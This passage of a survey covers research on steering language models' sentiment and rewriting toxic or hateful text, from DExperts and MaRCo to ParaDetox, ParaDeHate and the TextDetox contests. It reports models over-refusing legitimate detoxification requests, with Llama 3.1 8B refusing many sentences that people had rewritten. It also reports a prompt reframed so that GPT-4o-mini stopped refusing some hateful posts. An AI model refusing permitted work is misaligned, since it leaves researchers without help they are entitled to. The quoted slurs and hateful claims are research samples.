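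Liu and colleagues trained their sentiment experts on fewer than 5,000 film reviews each and set $\alpha$ to 3.2 in either direction. For openings that GPT-2 continued positively about half the time, an automatic classifier labelled 94% of continuations positive when DExperts steered towards positive sentiment and 4% when it steered towards negative. For openings that GPT-2 always continued negatively, only 36% were labelled positive under positive steering. Without the positive expert, this fell to 4%, which suggests that suppressing negative language isn't enough to produce positive language.

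An automatic toxicity test used 10,000 harmless openings, with 25 continuations of each. The share of openings with at least one toxic continuation fell from 52% with GPT-2 to 13% with DExperts. Human raters saw a smaller difference: they judged the DExperts text less toxic than GPT-2's only 10% more often than the reverse. But the raters compared single continuations, most of which were presumably harmless from either system, while the automatic test counted an opening if any of its 25 continuations was toxic.

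### Time and fluency

Liu and colleagues timed the methods on one graphics processor, writing continuations of up to 20 tokens:

| System | Seconds per continuation |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 0.094 |
| DExperts, small to large experts | 0.186–0.334 |
| GeDi | 0.276 |
| PPLM | 25.39 |

PPLM took about 270 times as long as GPT-2 alone, because it runs the model forwards and backwards several times for each word. The gap was smaller in the GeDi paper, where PPLM took 3.116 seconds per token, GeDi 0.095 and the unguided model 0.060. Yang and Klein needed 15 minutes to generate 420 passages with FUDGE and a few hours with PPLM.

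DExperts and GeDi also need training, but not much. The smallest sentiment experts took about half a minute each to train. With about 650 toxic comments and three minutes of training, DExperts reduced toxicity about as well as GeDi.

Stronger control makes the text less fluent. Liu and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is high when another language model assigns the text a low probability. Steering towards positive sentiment raised perplexity from 29 to 46 with DExperts, to 58 with GeDi and to 142 with PPLM, though occasional garbled outputs raised PPLM's average. DExperts users can lower $\alpha$ to make the text more fluent, but this weakens the control.

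### From continuing a text to rewriting one

Liu and colleagues adapted DExperts to rewrite existing text by replacing the base model with BART, a model trained to reconstruct damaged text. BART processed the original sentence and the rewrite so far, but the expert and anti-expert processed only the rewrite. The few examples they printed show large changes in content. "Oatmilk is tasty and good for the environment" became "Oatmilk is toxic and bad for the environment." A review that praised the food and complained of rude staff became "A very nice restaurant", which omits both the food and the complaint. Liu and colleagues presented this as a preliminary trial and concluded that rewriting needed more work.

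Dale and colleagues (2021) built ParaGeDi, which applies GeDi's reweighting to a paraphraser. The paraphraser favours words that restate the source sentence, and a guide model lowers the probability of words that are likely in toxic text. Only the paraphraser helps keep the meaning, so when a faithful word is also likely in toxic text, the result depends on whether the paraphraser favours it strongly enough to offset the guide model's penalty.

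Hallinan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Detoxifying Text with MARCO*, instead tried to confine the changes to the offensive words. Their system, MaRCo, hides one word of the sentence at a time and asks an expert and an anti-expert to predict it. It then measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities, $P^{+}$ and $P^{-}$, are:

$$d_i = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(P^{+} \,\Vert\, P^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(P^{-} \,\Vert\, P^{+})$$

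$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. MaRCo divides each distance by the sentence's average and masks the words whose result is above a threshold. In "Those clowns on the council", the anti-expert would probably give insults a much higher probability in the second position than the expert would, so MaRCo would mask "clowns". The two models' predictions should differ less at "council".

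MaRCo then writes the whole sentence again with a version of the DExperts rule that has separate strengths for the two guides:

$$P(X_i) = \text{softmax}(z_i + \alpha_1 z_i^{+} - \alpha_2 z_i^{-})$$

The base model receives the original sentence and tends to copy it. The expert and anti-expert receive the masked version, so their predictions differ most at the masked positions. If the difference is large enough, a new word replaces the masked one; otherwise the original word is restored.

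Hallinan and colleagues tested MaRCo on hateful posts and on microaggressions, which are often offensive without containing abusive words. They compared it with ParaGeDi and with CondBERT, also by Dale and colleagues, which finds toxic words with a word-based classifier and replaces them. Human raters chose MaRCo's rewrite as less toxic 2.2 times as often as CondBERT's and 1.9 times as often as ParaGeDi's. The table gives the automatic scores on one set of microaggressions and the share of rewrites that raters flagged as ungrammatical across all the sets. BERTScore uses embeddings to measure similarity to the original.

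| System | Toxicity | BERTScore | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 0.272 | – | – |
| CondBERT | 0.148 | 0.964 | 9.7% |
| ParaGeDi | 0.172 | 0.929 | 11.7% |
| MaRCo | 0.141 | 0.954 | 9.3% |

Nobody asked the raters whether the rewrites kept the meaning, and BERTScore, like other embedding similarities, gives higher scores to rewrites that copy the original. CondBERT has the highest similarity score, and in two of the paper's three examples it left the offensive part unchanged.

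The examples show why the missing question matters. One author complains of hating a neighbourhood because there are so many Black people around. MaRCo changed this to a complaint about "so many people around", which turns racism into a dislike of crowds. ParaGeDi's version is "I've been living here for a long time", which is harmless but no longer a complaint. In another post, the author refuses food touched by someone they call a slur for disabled people. ParaGeDi replaced the slur with "monk", and MaRCo with "human being". Each rewrite is less toxic but makes a claim that the original author didn't make. Like the hateful posts that PAN excluded from its contest, these posts have little neutral content to preserve.

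### Damage to minority dialects

Detoxification can also harm text that isn't toxic. Xu and colleagues (2021) found that it damages text in minority dialects. Hallinan and colleagues cite that work when they warn that their own method may minimise the speech of marginalised groups, because toxic and non-toxic meanings are hard to separate.

One likely cause is the training data, since an anti-expert learns from comments that people have marked as toxic. If a dialect's ordinary words are more common in those comments than in other comments, the anti-expert gives them higher logits and the formula makes them less likely, whatever they mean in the sentence.

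Automatic toxicity scores can hide damage to a text. Liu and colleagues point out that toxicity classifiers overestimate the toxicity of text that mentions minority groups or was written by people from racial minorities. This bias affects Perspective, the commercial classifier that they and Hallinan's team both used. A system that only replaced dialect words with standard English could therefore get a better toxicity score without removing anything offensive.

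### Contrasting two prompts

Later language models could follow a description of the wanted style, so researchers no longer had to train separate experts. He, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *Context Steering*, run the same model twice for each word, once with a sentence of context such as "I am a toddler" and once without it. They then exaggerate the difference:

$$z_{\text{new}} = z_{\text{with}} + \lambda\,(z_{\text{with}} - z_{\text{without}})$$

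Setting $\lambda$ to −1 removes the context's effect, 0 gives ordinary prompting, and higher values strengthen the effect. Fifteen people rated how well 70 film descriptions by Llama 2 suited a stated taste, and the ratings rose with $\lambda$ (a rank correlation of 0.67). The test measured personalisation, not sentiment or accuracy, but some of the published examples differ in content as well as style. For a user who likes comedies, the model at the strongest setting wrote that the acting in *Blade Runner 2049*, a mostly serious film, provided comic relief. When a user mentioned a poor school grade in science and $\lambda$ was −3, the model called Newton's second law "the law of torque" and explained rotation instead of the relation between force and acceleration.

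Trache (2026), in *STEER-Away*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared two such rules on Llama 3.1 8B. One pushes the model away from its own behaviour under a prompt to be hostile. The other is the DExperts rule, with a prompt to be respectful as the expert and the hostile prompt as the anti-expert. For each question, Trache had an answer that a real user had accepted, and measured how far the model's answer was from it on six of Perspective's scores, including insult and threat. At the weakest setting both rules increased the distance. At the strongest, these were the results:

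| Rule | Reduction in distance | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 70.60% |
| Away from the hostile prompt | 9.58% | 68.48% |
| Towards the respectful prompt and away from the hostile one | 12.65% | 70.22% |

As with DExperts, steering worked better when it used both a positive and a negative direction, which here also did less damage to the model's performance on knowledge questions. But the scores are automatic and don't account for what an answer claims. When the question was whether to close the borders and turn back boats, the unsteered answer was "No", with the reason that doing so wouldn't stop migration. The steered answer was that experts advise against it and suggest increased border security. By Trache's measure, the steered answer was 95% closer to the accepted answer, but it also took a softer stance and attributed a recommendation to unnamed experts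 who weren't in the unsteered answer.

### Setting the sentiment of one sentence

All these methods apply one setting to a whole text. Masoudian, Frohmann and colleagues (2026), in *SENSESHIFT*, published in August, set the sentiment of a single sentence within a longer document, on a scale from −1 to 1. Their program works in three stages:

1. VADER, a rule-based sentiment scorer, rates every sentence in a collection of stories or reviews. The program rounds each score to the nearest 0.1 and puts it in front of the sentence as a special token.
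2. A model called ModernBERT learns to fill in hidden words, with 40% of the text masked and the sentiment tokens always visible. Unlike GPT-2, it uses the text on both sides of a gap.
3. To change a sentence, the program replaces its sentiment token with the wanted one, masks every word in the sentence and fills in new words from left to right.

Unlike DExperts, which corrects the logits, SENSESHIFT controls sentiment through training and the token. In the table, error is the average distance between the requested and measured sentiment, and accuracy is the share of sentences in the right category (positive, neutral or negative).

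| System | Stories: error | Stories: accuracy | Reviews: error | Reviews: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SENSESHIFT, 0.4 billion parameters | 0.20 | 78% | 0.26 | 69% |
| Gemma 2 2B, trained with the same tokens | 0.21 | 75% | 0.30 | 67% |
| OSS-120B, prompted | 0.30 | 66% | 0.31 | 64% |
| GPT-4o mini, prompted | 0.44 | 54% | 0.42 | 49% |

Steering vectors, which act on a model's activations, did worse, with errors above 0.5. The comparison favours the trained systems because VADER produced both their training scores and the test scores, while the prompted models were given only a target number. Masoudian and colleagues also acknowledge that stronger models might narrow the gap. Eight people compared SENSESHIFT with the trained Gemma model on 100 documents. They preferred SENSESHIFT's sentiment in 31.0% of cases and Gemma's in 28.3%, and chose both or neither in the rest. The two models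 nearly tied, though SENSESHIFT is about a fifth of Gemma's size.

SENSESHIFT keeps the rest of the document unchanged, but it cannot preserve the content of the sentence it replaces. Every word of that sentence is hidden, so the model uses only the surrounding text and the wanted sentiment. The content test checks whether the new sentence resembles its neighbours and whether the names in it appear elsewhere in the document. In a news report on the Eastfield clinic, SENSESHIFT could replace the angry sentence with a calm one that fits the paragraph and passes this test. However, it could reliably give the date or the number of patients only if another sentence mentioned them.

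## Training models to rewrite toxic and hateful sentences (from 2021)

In 2021 researchers began to collect pairs of sentences with the same intended meaning, one toxic and one polite, which earlier rewriting systems had lacked. A model can learn directly from this parallel data which words to change and which to keep. This works well for swearing and many insults. Hate speech is harder because some posts are hateful in what they claim, so a model can't remove the hate while preserving the content.

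### Paying people to write the pairs

Dementieva, Ustyantsev and colleagues (2021) published the first collection in *parallel detoxification dataset*, a small set of polite versions of 1,108 toxic sentences. One pair replaces "scaring the shit out of me" with "really scaring me", which keeps the fear and drops the obscenity. Another turns the insult that Trump's supporters are "seriously messed up" into a statement that they are misled, which is a different criticism.

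Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022), in *ParaDetox*, collected far more pairs by dividing the work into three small online tasks for paid crowd workers:

1. A worker rewrites a toxic sentence so that it no longer sounds offensive but means the same.
2. Other workers compare the two sentences and decide whether they mean the same.
3. Others read only the rewrite and decide whether it contains insults or swear words.

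Workers got paid for a rewrite only if it passed both checks. They could also say they couldn't rewrite a sentence, for instance because removing the offence would change the meaning, and they got paid for this answer if at least one other worker agreed. Logacheva and colleagues included this option because workers who have to rewrite everything produce many bad rewrites.

Workers were given 21,000 sentences to rewrite, 7,000 each from Twitter, Reddit and a set of online comments released by Jigsaw, a unit of Google. They produced 20,437 acceptable rewrites of 12,610 sentences, at a cost of $811.55. The Jigsaw comments were the hardest, and workers managed to rewrite only 3,054 of them. Swearing probably explains part of the difference, because when the offence isn't a swear word, a worker has to find another way to say the same thing. Removing or replacing common swear words accounted for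 28% of the edits to Reddit sentences and 22% for Twitter, but only 3% for Jigsaw.

Most workers changed very little, and the average was 1.36 edits per sentence. Some went too far, replacing ordinary words such as "dead" and "murder" with euphemisms, which could blur a fact in a news report.

### Learning from pairs

Logacheva and colleagues then fine-tuned BART, the text-reconstruction model, on their pairs. For a toxic sentence $x$ and a human rewrite $y$, this kind of training minimises

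$$L = -\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

where $y_t$ is word number $t$ of the rewrite and $y_{<t}$ stands for the words before it. The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to each word that the human writer chose.

One pair in the collection rewrites "some idiots no longer believe in national sovereignty" by replacing "idiots" with "people". Before this training, BART almost always copies its input, so after "some" it gives "idiots" a high probability, and the loss at that word is large. Training raises the probability of "people" and reinforces copying for the other words, where copying is correct. The cross-aligned autoencoder of 2017 had no term in its loss that compared a rewrite with its source. Here, people made that comparison in advance by confirming that the two sentences match.

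Six language-technology researchers judged the outputs of several systems on 200 test sentences. The table gives the share of outputs that passed each test and the average embedding similarity to the original. CondBERT (a word replacer) and ParaGeDi (a guided paraphraser) are the older systems from the previous section.

| System | Embedding similarity | Same content | Not toxic | Fluent | Passed all three |
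|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete swear words | 0.93 | 44.5% | 78.5% | 36.5% | 21% |
| CondBERT | 0.77 | 25.0% | 93.5% | 61.5% | 15% |
| ParaGeDi | 0.71 | 41.5% | 93.0% | 87.0% | 37% |
| BART trained on ParaDetox | 0.86 | 92.5% | 83.0% | 96.0% | 76% |

Training on pairs more than doubled the share of fully successful rewrites, though the trained model left more toxicity in place than CondBERT or ParaGeDi did. The trained model, BART, was better at preserving content. In a complaint that the economies of Venezuela and Iraq are "still shit", for example, the swear word expresses a judgement as well as a feeling, and deleting it removes both. CondBERT wrote that the economies "still exist today" and ParaGeDi that they are "still intact". Only the trained BART kept the judgement, writing that they are "still bad". ParaGeDi also turned an angry refusal to obey into a promise to do as told.

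A model trained on 1,000 pairs got an automatic joint score of 0.62, close to the 0.68 of a model trained on the full collection. But Logacheva and colleagues found almost no correlation between the automatic joint score and the human one, so a human test is needed to confirm that the difference is small.

### The TextDetox contests

Later work used the same three tasks as a template for other languages. *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2024* (Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest with about 1,000 pairs in each of nine languages, from Amharic to Ukrainian. Human raters' judgements determined the final ranking. For 100 sentences per language, they saw the original and the rewrite in random order and chose the more offensive one. They also judged whether the two meant something similar and whether each was intelligible and correct. The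 organisers combined the three results into one score for each rewrite.

Rykov, Zaytsev and colleagues (2024) submitted one of the strongest entries, described in *SmurfCat at PAN 2024 TextDetox*. They used machine translation to produce extra pairs and fine-tuned a model with 3.7 billion parameters. Their entry came first in the automatic evaluation, with 0.52, and second in the human one, with 0.74. The human score is probably higher because the automatic formula included overlap with a single human rewrite, so an equally good rewrite in different words lost points.

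In 2025 the organisers added six languages and stopped using human raters. According to *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025* (Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues, 2025), they ranked entries by the automatic formula and the fine-tuned language model described earlier. That model, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, gave human-written rewrites an average score of 0.82. Such a model can make errors that people don't. Most of the ratings it was trained on were positive, and none of the models the organisers tried had a correlation above 0.35 with human ratings of fluency.

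Careful human rewrites also weaken the feeling. For the French part of the contest, a linguist rewrote 600 toxic comments by hand, and the organisers had a language model, Qwen2.5 72B, rate how much each had changed. It rated 10.8% as having the same content, 61.6% as slightly changed in tone, 24.3% as reduced in emotional intensity and only 3.3% as having lost content. On this scale, weaker feeling counts as a step towards lost content, although in detoxification this is often part of the aim.

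### Scoring higher than people

By automatic scores, models have already overtaken human writers. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Text Detoxification*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a fifth of the ParaDetox pairs, leaving out those with low embedding similarity. They then continued training without human rewrites. For each toxic sentence $s$ the model wrote four candidates, and each candidate $o$ earned the reward

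$$R(s,o) = \lambda\cdot \text{NonToxic}(o) + \text{Sim}(s,o)$$

where NonToxic is a classifier's probability that the candidate is harmless, Sim is embedding similarity to the original, and $\lambda$ is a weight. The program subtracts the average reward of the four from each reward and divides by their standard deviation. Training then makes the candidates with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour.

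| ParaDetox test set (automatic scores, out of 100) | Non-toxic | Similarity | Fluency | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rewrites | 95.5 | 77.3 | 88.2 | 65.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after both stages | 96.0 | 82.4 | 88.4 | 69.6 |

The figures don't support Yu and colleagues' conclusion that their model outperforms human annotators. Nearly all of the model's lead comes from its similarity score, which the human writers had no reason to maximise, whereas the model's reward included a measure of the same kind. If the model calmed the sentence about the Eastfield clinic but wrote 40 patients instead of 400, the reward would hardly change. Nobody asked people to compare the model's rewrites with the human ones.

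The training did improve the model on unfamiliar text. Its joint score on a different set of toxic posts was 51.3, compared with 44.5 for the same model fine-tuned on all the ParaDetox pairs without the reward stage.

Pairs of toxic sentences and their rewrites can also train a model to write less toxic text itself. Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026), in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, had models write replies, flag toxic sentences in them and rewrite those sentences. Further training then raised the probability of each rewrite relative to its toxic original. With Llama 3.1 8B, the share of toxic replies to provocative prompts fell from 39.5% to 20.0% using these self-written pairs, and to 27.8% using pairs from ParaDetox. The self-written pairs had an advantage in this comparison because they came from the same collection of prompts as the test.

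### Replacing the crowd workers with GPT-4o-mini

ParaDetox contains mostly insults and swearing. To get pairs for hate speech, Yuan, Nie and colleagues kept the three tasks but had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini do them all. They first tested the idea on ParaDetox's toxic sentences. They trained one copy of BART on the human pairs and another on pairs written by GPT-4o-mini, then tested each on held-out sentences from the collection it was trained on.

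| Source of the training pairs | Style accuracy | Content preservation | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.91 |

Yuan and colleagues describe the two as comparable, although the content scores differ by 0.15. The model trained on GPT-4o-mini's pairs may have lost more of the meaning or only changed more of the words. Crowd workers usually made one or two edits, while Yu and colleagues observe that prompted language models often restructure the entire sentence. A model trained on such rewrites would presumably do the same.

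The new collection, ParaDeHate, began as a merged set of 11,905 posts that earlier researchers had labelled as hate speech. GPT-4o-mini at first refused to rewrite 4,103 of them. A longer prompt, which described the task as promoting respectful communication, produced rewrites for 474 of those. The final collection has 8,276 pairs, and the whole job cost $3.39.

Those numbers add up exactly: 11,905 minus 4,103 plus 474 is 8,276. So either the checks on meaning and toxicity rejected nothing, or the 4,103 includes rewrites that failed them. GPT-4o-mini was also checking its own work. In the ParaDetox trial, Yuan and colleagues compared its judgments on meaning with a simple cut-off on embedding similarity and found only moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.55).

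They then trained BART on ParaDeHate and compared it with older systems:

| System | Style accuracy | Content preservation | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the post | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Delete toxic words | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.39 |
| Mask toxic words and fill the gaps | 0.43 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Delete-retrieve-generate, template version | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| Delete-retrieve-generate, retrieval version | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
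| CondBERT | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| ParaGeDi | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| BART trained on ParaDeHate | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o-mini's own rewrites | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

The paper's text lists the trained BART's fluency as 0.78, but in the results table 0.78 is its content score and its fluency is 0.71. The table is almost certainly right, because the text later describes ParaGeDi's content score of 0.72 as lower than BART's. The trained model therefore leads the older systems by 0.09 on fluency, but leads only those that actually removed the toxicity on content.

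The very low scores of delete-retrieve-generate, which swaps marked phrases for others, call for some caution because Yuan and colleagues ran the older systems on the hateful posts without retraining them. On ParaDetox sentences, the template version had scored 0.82 for content, measured with a different embedding model, and 0.69 for fluency. The fluency of 0.01 on the hateful posts suggests that the system was not prepared for such text.

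### Reading the content scores

An output with a content score of 0.26 is probably about something different from its source. A score of 0.95 or more with low style accuracy suggests near-copies. Between these scores, embedding similarity can't distinguish lost meaning from changed wording. In the ParaDetox evaluation, deleting swear words had the highest similarity of the four systems in the table, 0.93, but human judges found the same content in fewer than half of its outputs. They found it more than twice as often in the outputs of the trained BART, which had a lower similarity score.

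The ideal similarity score for a hate speech rewrite is also unclear. If a post consists of a slur and a complaint about parking, a good rewrite removes the slur, which lowers its similarity to the original. GPT-4o-mini's average of 0.74 therefore includes both losses the researchers wanted and losses they didn't, and nobody has measured the proportions. Measuring them would require listing the claims in each post, deciding which ones the rewrite should keep, and checking whether it kept them.

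The style column is also flawed because the toxicity classifier classified 31% of the hateful posts as non-toxic when they were unchanged. The figure was 2% for unchanged ParaDetox sentences, partly because Logacheva and colleagues had used a similar classifier to choose them. Some of the 31% may be mislabeled. One of the printed examples complains about people who always agree with its author, which isn't hate speech by any usual definition. Others are presumably hateful but don't contain the words that the classifier learned to detect.

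### What a refusal means

GPT-4o-mini never rewrote 3,629 of the 11,905 hateful posts (30%). Yuan and colleagues removed these posts, reasoning that they might be meaningless or too toxic to fix, and compared this to crowd workers' option to decline. But a crowd worker who declines has usually tried to find a polite version, while a language model may refuse any input that contains a slur because its developers trained it to avoid such material.

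The best evidence comes from the 671 test sentences of ParaDetox, all of which people had already rewritten. Logacheva and colleagues had checked the set by hand to exclude sentences that nobody could detoxify. When Yu and colleagues gave these sentences to Llama 3.1 8B, it refused 278 of them with only an instruction and 213 when the prompt also contained five examples. After training with the reward for harmless and similar rewrites, but without any human rewrites, it refused 99. The sentences were the same each time, so the number of refusals depended on the prompt and the training.

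Yuan and colleagues had seen the same thing in a test on 20 ParaDetox sentences, where GPT-4o complied with 70% of requests and GPT-4o-mini with 80%. Both models date from 2024, so these rates don't describe current models.

Refusals also make the remaining posts easier to rewrite than hate speech in general, because models are more likely to reject the more hateful posts. For example, for the French data in the 2025 contest, the organisers asked a large Llama model which comments people could detoxify. It rejected about half of the most toxic Reddit comments, but only 22% of the moderately toxic ones.

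People also often decline to rewrite a sentence. Dementieva, Babakov and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora*, report 1,103 rewritten sentences from 3,521 German candidates and 1,007 from 2,328 Hindi ones. For the 2025 Japanese data, an annotator considered 3,488 sentences from an anonymous forum, rewrote 600, and gave up on most of the others because the whole text was toxic. That reason is a judgement about the text, unlike a model's refusal. These shares aren't exact failure rates, because the collectors wanted about 1,000 pairs per language in 2024 and 600 in 2025, and some may have stopped when they had enough.

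### Is the hate in the wording or in the claim?

Detoxification assumes that a toxic sentence has a harmless meaning that someone could express politely. Yuan and colleagues extend this assumption to hate speech by describing the goal as a non-toxic text that is "semantically equivalent" to the original, which treats hate as a matter of wording.

The opposing view is that the hateful part of a post is often a claim, for example that the members of some group are stupid or unfit to be parents. A rewrite that keeps the claim still demeans the group, however polite the words, and one that leaves it out no longer says what the author said. This argument depends on the definition of hate speech. Someone who counts only abusive words as hate can reject it, but must then treat a polite statement that a group is inferior as harmless.

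ParaDetox contains evidence that toxicity can be removed from some sentences without changing their content, but not from others. Replacing "some idiots" with "some people" removes the contempt from a sentence about national sovereignty but keeps its point. But crowd workers could find no acceptable version of "obviously feminists cant be good mothers or wives", which has no swear word or slur to remove. Logacheva and colleagues left such posts out of the dataset. They also cite a comment that dismisses Wikipedia as a bunch of American racists, whose content they consider as offensive as its form.

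Later collections deliberately exclude the disputed cases. The 2024 and 2025 contests left out direct hate towards groups. *MultiParaDetox* (2024), which adapted the method to new languages, recommends choosing only sentences in which fewer than half the words are toxic, so that some meaningful content remains. High scores on these collections are good evidence that models can remove abusive wording, but not of how they handle demeaning claims, because the researchers had removed those beforehand.

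ParaDeHate should be the better test because its posts come from hate speech collections, but none of the six sample pairs that Yuan and colleagues print contains a general claim about a group. In one, a golf fan uses a slur for disabled people and wants somebody to choke a spectator who keeps shouting. GPT-4o-mini changes this to a request for somebody to "stop the person", which is a fair rewrite if the choking was a figure of speech. In another, the writer repeats Donald Trump's remark about congresswoman Maxine Waters's IQ and adds a string of racist and sexist insults. In the rewrite, Trump "did not include additional negative descriptors". This keeps the fact that Trump made the remark but removes the writer's contempt for Waters, and a reader could take it as a comment on Trump's restraint.

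There is a clearer case in the detoxification prompt that Yu and colleagues published in July 2025, which gives the model five sample rewrites to imitate. One original sentence accuses the Catholic Church of being "more welcoming of the unrepentant, serial rapist than a married homosexual". Its sample rewrite is "The church is full of unrighteous people". This replaces a claim about how the church treats two kinds of people with a claim about its members' character. Neither claim implies the other, and the rewrite arguably insults more people.

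The original contains no swear words, so a rewriter could make it inoffensive only by changing the accusation. A calmer version could keep the accusation: "The Catholic Church accepts unrepentant rapists more readily than married gay people." This is still harsh, but it isn't hate speech, because it criticises an institution's conduct and doesn't demean anyone for belonging to a group. The accusation therefore didn't need to be replaced. The same prompt asks the model to preserve the "original viewpoint" and remove "politically sensitive material", but a model can't do both for a sentence like this one.

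### Labelling posts that nobody can detoxify

*DetoxLLM* (2024) describes a system that rewrites a text and then warns the user if the meaning has probably changed. To decide this, a classifier trained to recognise paraphrases compares the rewrite with the original. If they aren't paraphrases, the system treats the text as non-detoxifiable.

The classifier's developers tested it on toxic sentences paired with human rewrites from ParaDetox, which served as examples of preserved meaning. As examples of changed meaning, they used their own model's rewrites of sentences that the crowd workers had failed to rewrite. They report that the classifier clearly outperformed models trained on ordinary paraphrases. They conclude that the task needs a dedicated classifier, because the other models may misjudge whether a toxic sentence and its polite version mean the same thing.

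The test's developers scored the classifier on the assumption that whenever people had failed to rewrite a sentence, the machine's version must have changed the meaning. This assumption is weak because workers also gave up on sentences that were unclear or not toxic at all, and a model may well have paraphrased some of those faithfully. Still, giving a warning is more honest than giving a rewrite that drops the author's claim without notice. The experiment also shows the opposite problem to refusal, since a language model will often produce a fluent, polite sentence for a post that people couldn't detoxify. An answer therefore doesn't prove that the post had a harmless version.

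### Lowering the intensity of hate

Another response is to make a hateful post less intense without requiring that the result be free of hate. Masud and colleagues (2022) proposed this approach, which they called hate speech normalisation. Their system estimates how intense the hate in a post is, finds the phrases responsible, and rewrites them in milder terms. It also relies on parallel data, in which each hateful post is paired with a less intense version.

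Softening a hateful sentence avoids the choice between a hateful rewrite and an unfaithful one, just as changing "awful" to "poor" avoids reversing a restaurant review. For example, a post that calls a group vermin might become one that says the author dislikes them. This keeps the author's hostility but removes the dehumanising comparison. Whether the rewrite is faithful depends on whether "vermin" expressed strong dislike or made a claim about what the group's members are, which the milder version would change.

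Normalisation suits a tool that suggests a milder draft before someone posts, because the author can accept or reject the change. It does little to help a moderator decide whether a post breaks a rule against demeaning a group, because the milder version may break the same rule.

### Fear speech

Fear speech tries to make readers afraid of an ethnic or religious group, usually by presenting it as a threat, and can leave a rewriter with no toxic wording to soften. Saha, Mathew and colleagues (2021) studied fear speech in public WhatsApp groups in India that discussed politics. They found that it tends to spread faster than other messages and that toxic speech detectors may miss it because it contains so little abusive language. Saha and colleagues (2023) also found almost no toxic wording in fear speech on the social network Gab, and suggested that this makes it look plausible.

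A calmly worded message can still be harmful, as in this invented example: "They have bought four houses on our street this year. In ten years there will be none of us left." The first sentence might be true, but the message is harmful because it suggests that a group of neighbours is an invading force. A detoxification system would probably return it unchanged and score well on the usual measures, because the classifier would find no toxicity and the content score would be a perfect 1.00. Rewriting a cruder message in this style could even make it more persuasive.

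### Which posts have a harmless version

The dispute is easier to settle for particular kinds of post than for hate speech as a whole.

| Kind of post | Example | Result of a faithful, calm rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Swearing for emphasis | An obscene complaint about a broken computer | Harmless |
| An insult added to a separate claim | "Some idiots no longer believe in national sovereignty" | Harmless, without the contempt |
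| A slur used as the name of a group, in an otherwise neutral statement | A remark about who has moved in next door | Harmless once a neutral name replaces the slur |
| An insult that is the whole message | "They simply are too stupid to do otherwise" | A milder insult |
| A demeaning claim about a group | "Feminists can't be good mothers or wives" | Still hateful |
| Fear speech | The message about the four houses | Still hateful, and hardly changed |

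The view that toxicity lies in the wording is right for the first three kinds, which is why training on pairs has worked so well on ParaDetox and in the contests. The opposing view is right for demeaning claims and fear speech. Better models or more pairs won't change that, because the task requires preserving the content, and the content itself is toxic. A message that is only an insult falls between these cases. A rewriter can make it milder, but it contains no neutral statement to preserve.

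Many real posts combine several kinds of toxic content. Suppose a post says that the council closed Eastfield's clinic, refers to a group of immigrants with a slur, and calls them parasites who used up its budget. A rewriter can keep the closure, replace the slur and remove any swearing. The budget statement is a factual claim that may be true or false, and it can stay in neutral words. Calling the immigrants parasites is demeaning in any wording. A rewriter can leave that claim out and tell the reader so, or describe it with a sentence such as "The author also describes the immigrants in dehumanising terms." That sentence tells the reader the author's attitude, but the result then describes the post and is no longer something its author would have written.

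## Instructions, in-context examples and fine-tuning of a model's own tone (from 2022)

A model trained on pairs of toxic and polite sentences learns one kind of rewriting. Larger language models can follow a description of almost any tone, and developers can also train them to use one tone in everything they write. A model trained this way usually answers questions instead of rewriting sentences, so researchers check its answers against known facts.

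### Rewriting by instruction

A prompt can change a model's tone without changing its weights, but only if the model follows the prompt as an instruction. Early large models were trained only to continue text, so they didn't always produce a rewrite when prompted to rewrite a passage.

Reif, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *A Recipe for Arbitrary Text Style Transfer with Large Language Models*, presented at a conference in 2022, compared three kinds of prompt:

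- A zero-shot prompt contains only the sentence and the request. For the clinic sentence, it could end with "Here is a rewrite of the text, which is calmer:", and the model would write what comes next.
- A few-shot prompt first gives in-context examples of the same change, such as five angry sentences with calm versions. Somebody has to write new examples for each new tone.
- An "augmented zero-shot" prompt gives examples of other kinds of rewriting before the request. These show the model the format, and the same examples work for any tone.

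With only a request, Google's LaMDA model failed to return a usable rewrite 25.4% of the time. Asked to make a remark about an ugly dress more positive, it might reply "Sounds like you are a great writer!" With examples of other rewrites, it failed only 0.6% of the time. Reif and colleagues also tested a version of LaMDA trained for dialogue on Yelp sentences, where the task was to reverse the sentiment:

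| Method | Target sentiment | BLEU against human rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-aligned autoencoder (2017) | 73.4% | 17.6 |
| Delete, retrieve and generate (2018) | 86.2% | 31.1 |
| LaMDA, request only | 59.1% | 17.6 |
| LaMDA, five examples of the same change | 94.3% | 13.6 |
| LaMDA, examples of other rewrites | 90.6% | 10.4 |

The prompted model matched the wanted sentiment more often than these trained systems, but its wording was further from the human rewrites, so its BLEU scores were lower. A low BLEU score alone isn't evidence of lost content, because near-copies tend to score higher, but Reif and colleagues attribute the low scores to added information. In a test of six less common styles, inputs averaged 66 characters, the model's outputs 107 and human paraphrases 82. One input described an old man in a weatherbeaten coat in the middle of a street. The "more melodramatic" version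 gave him sunken eyes, and the "more descriptive" version added snow and a telephone booth.

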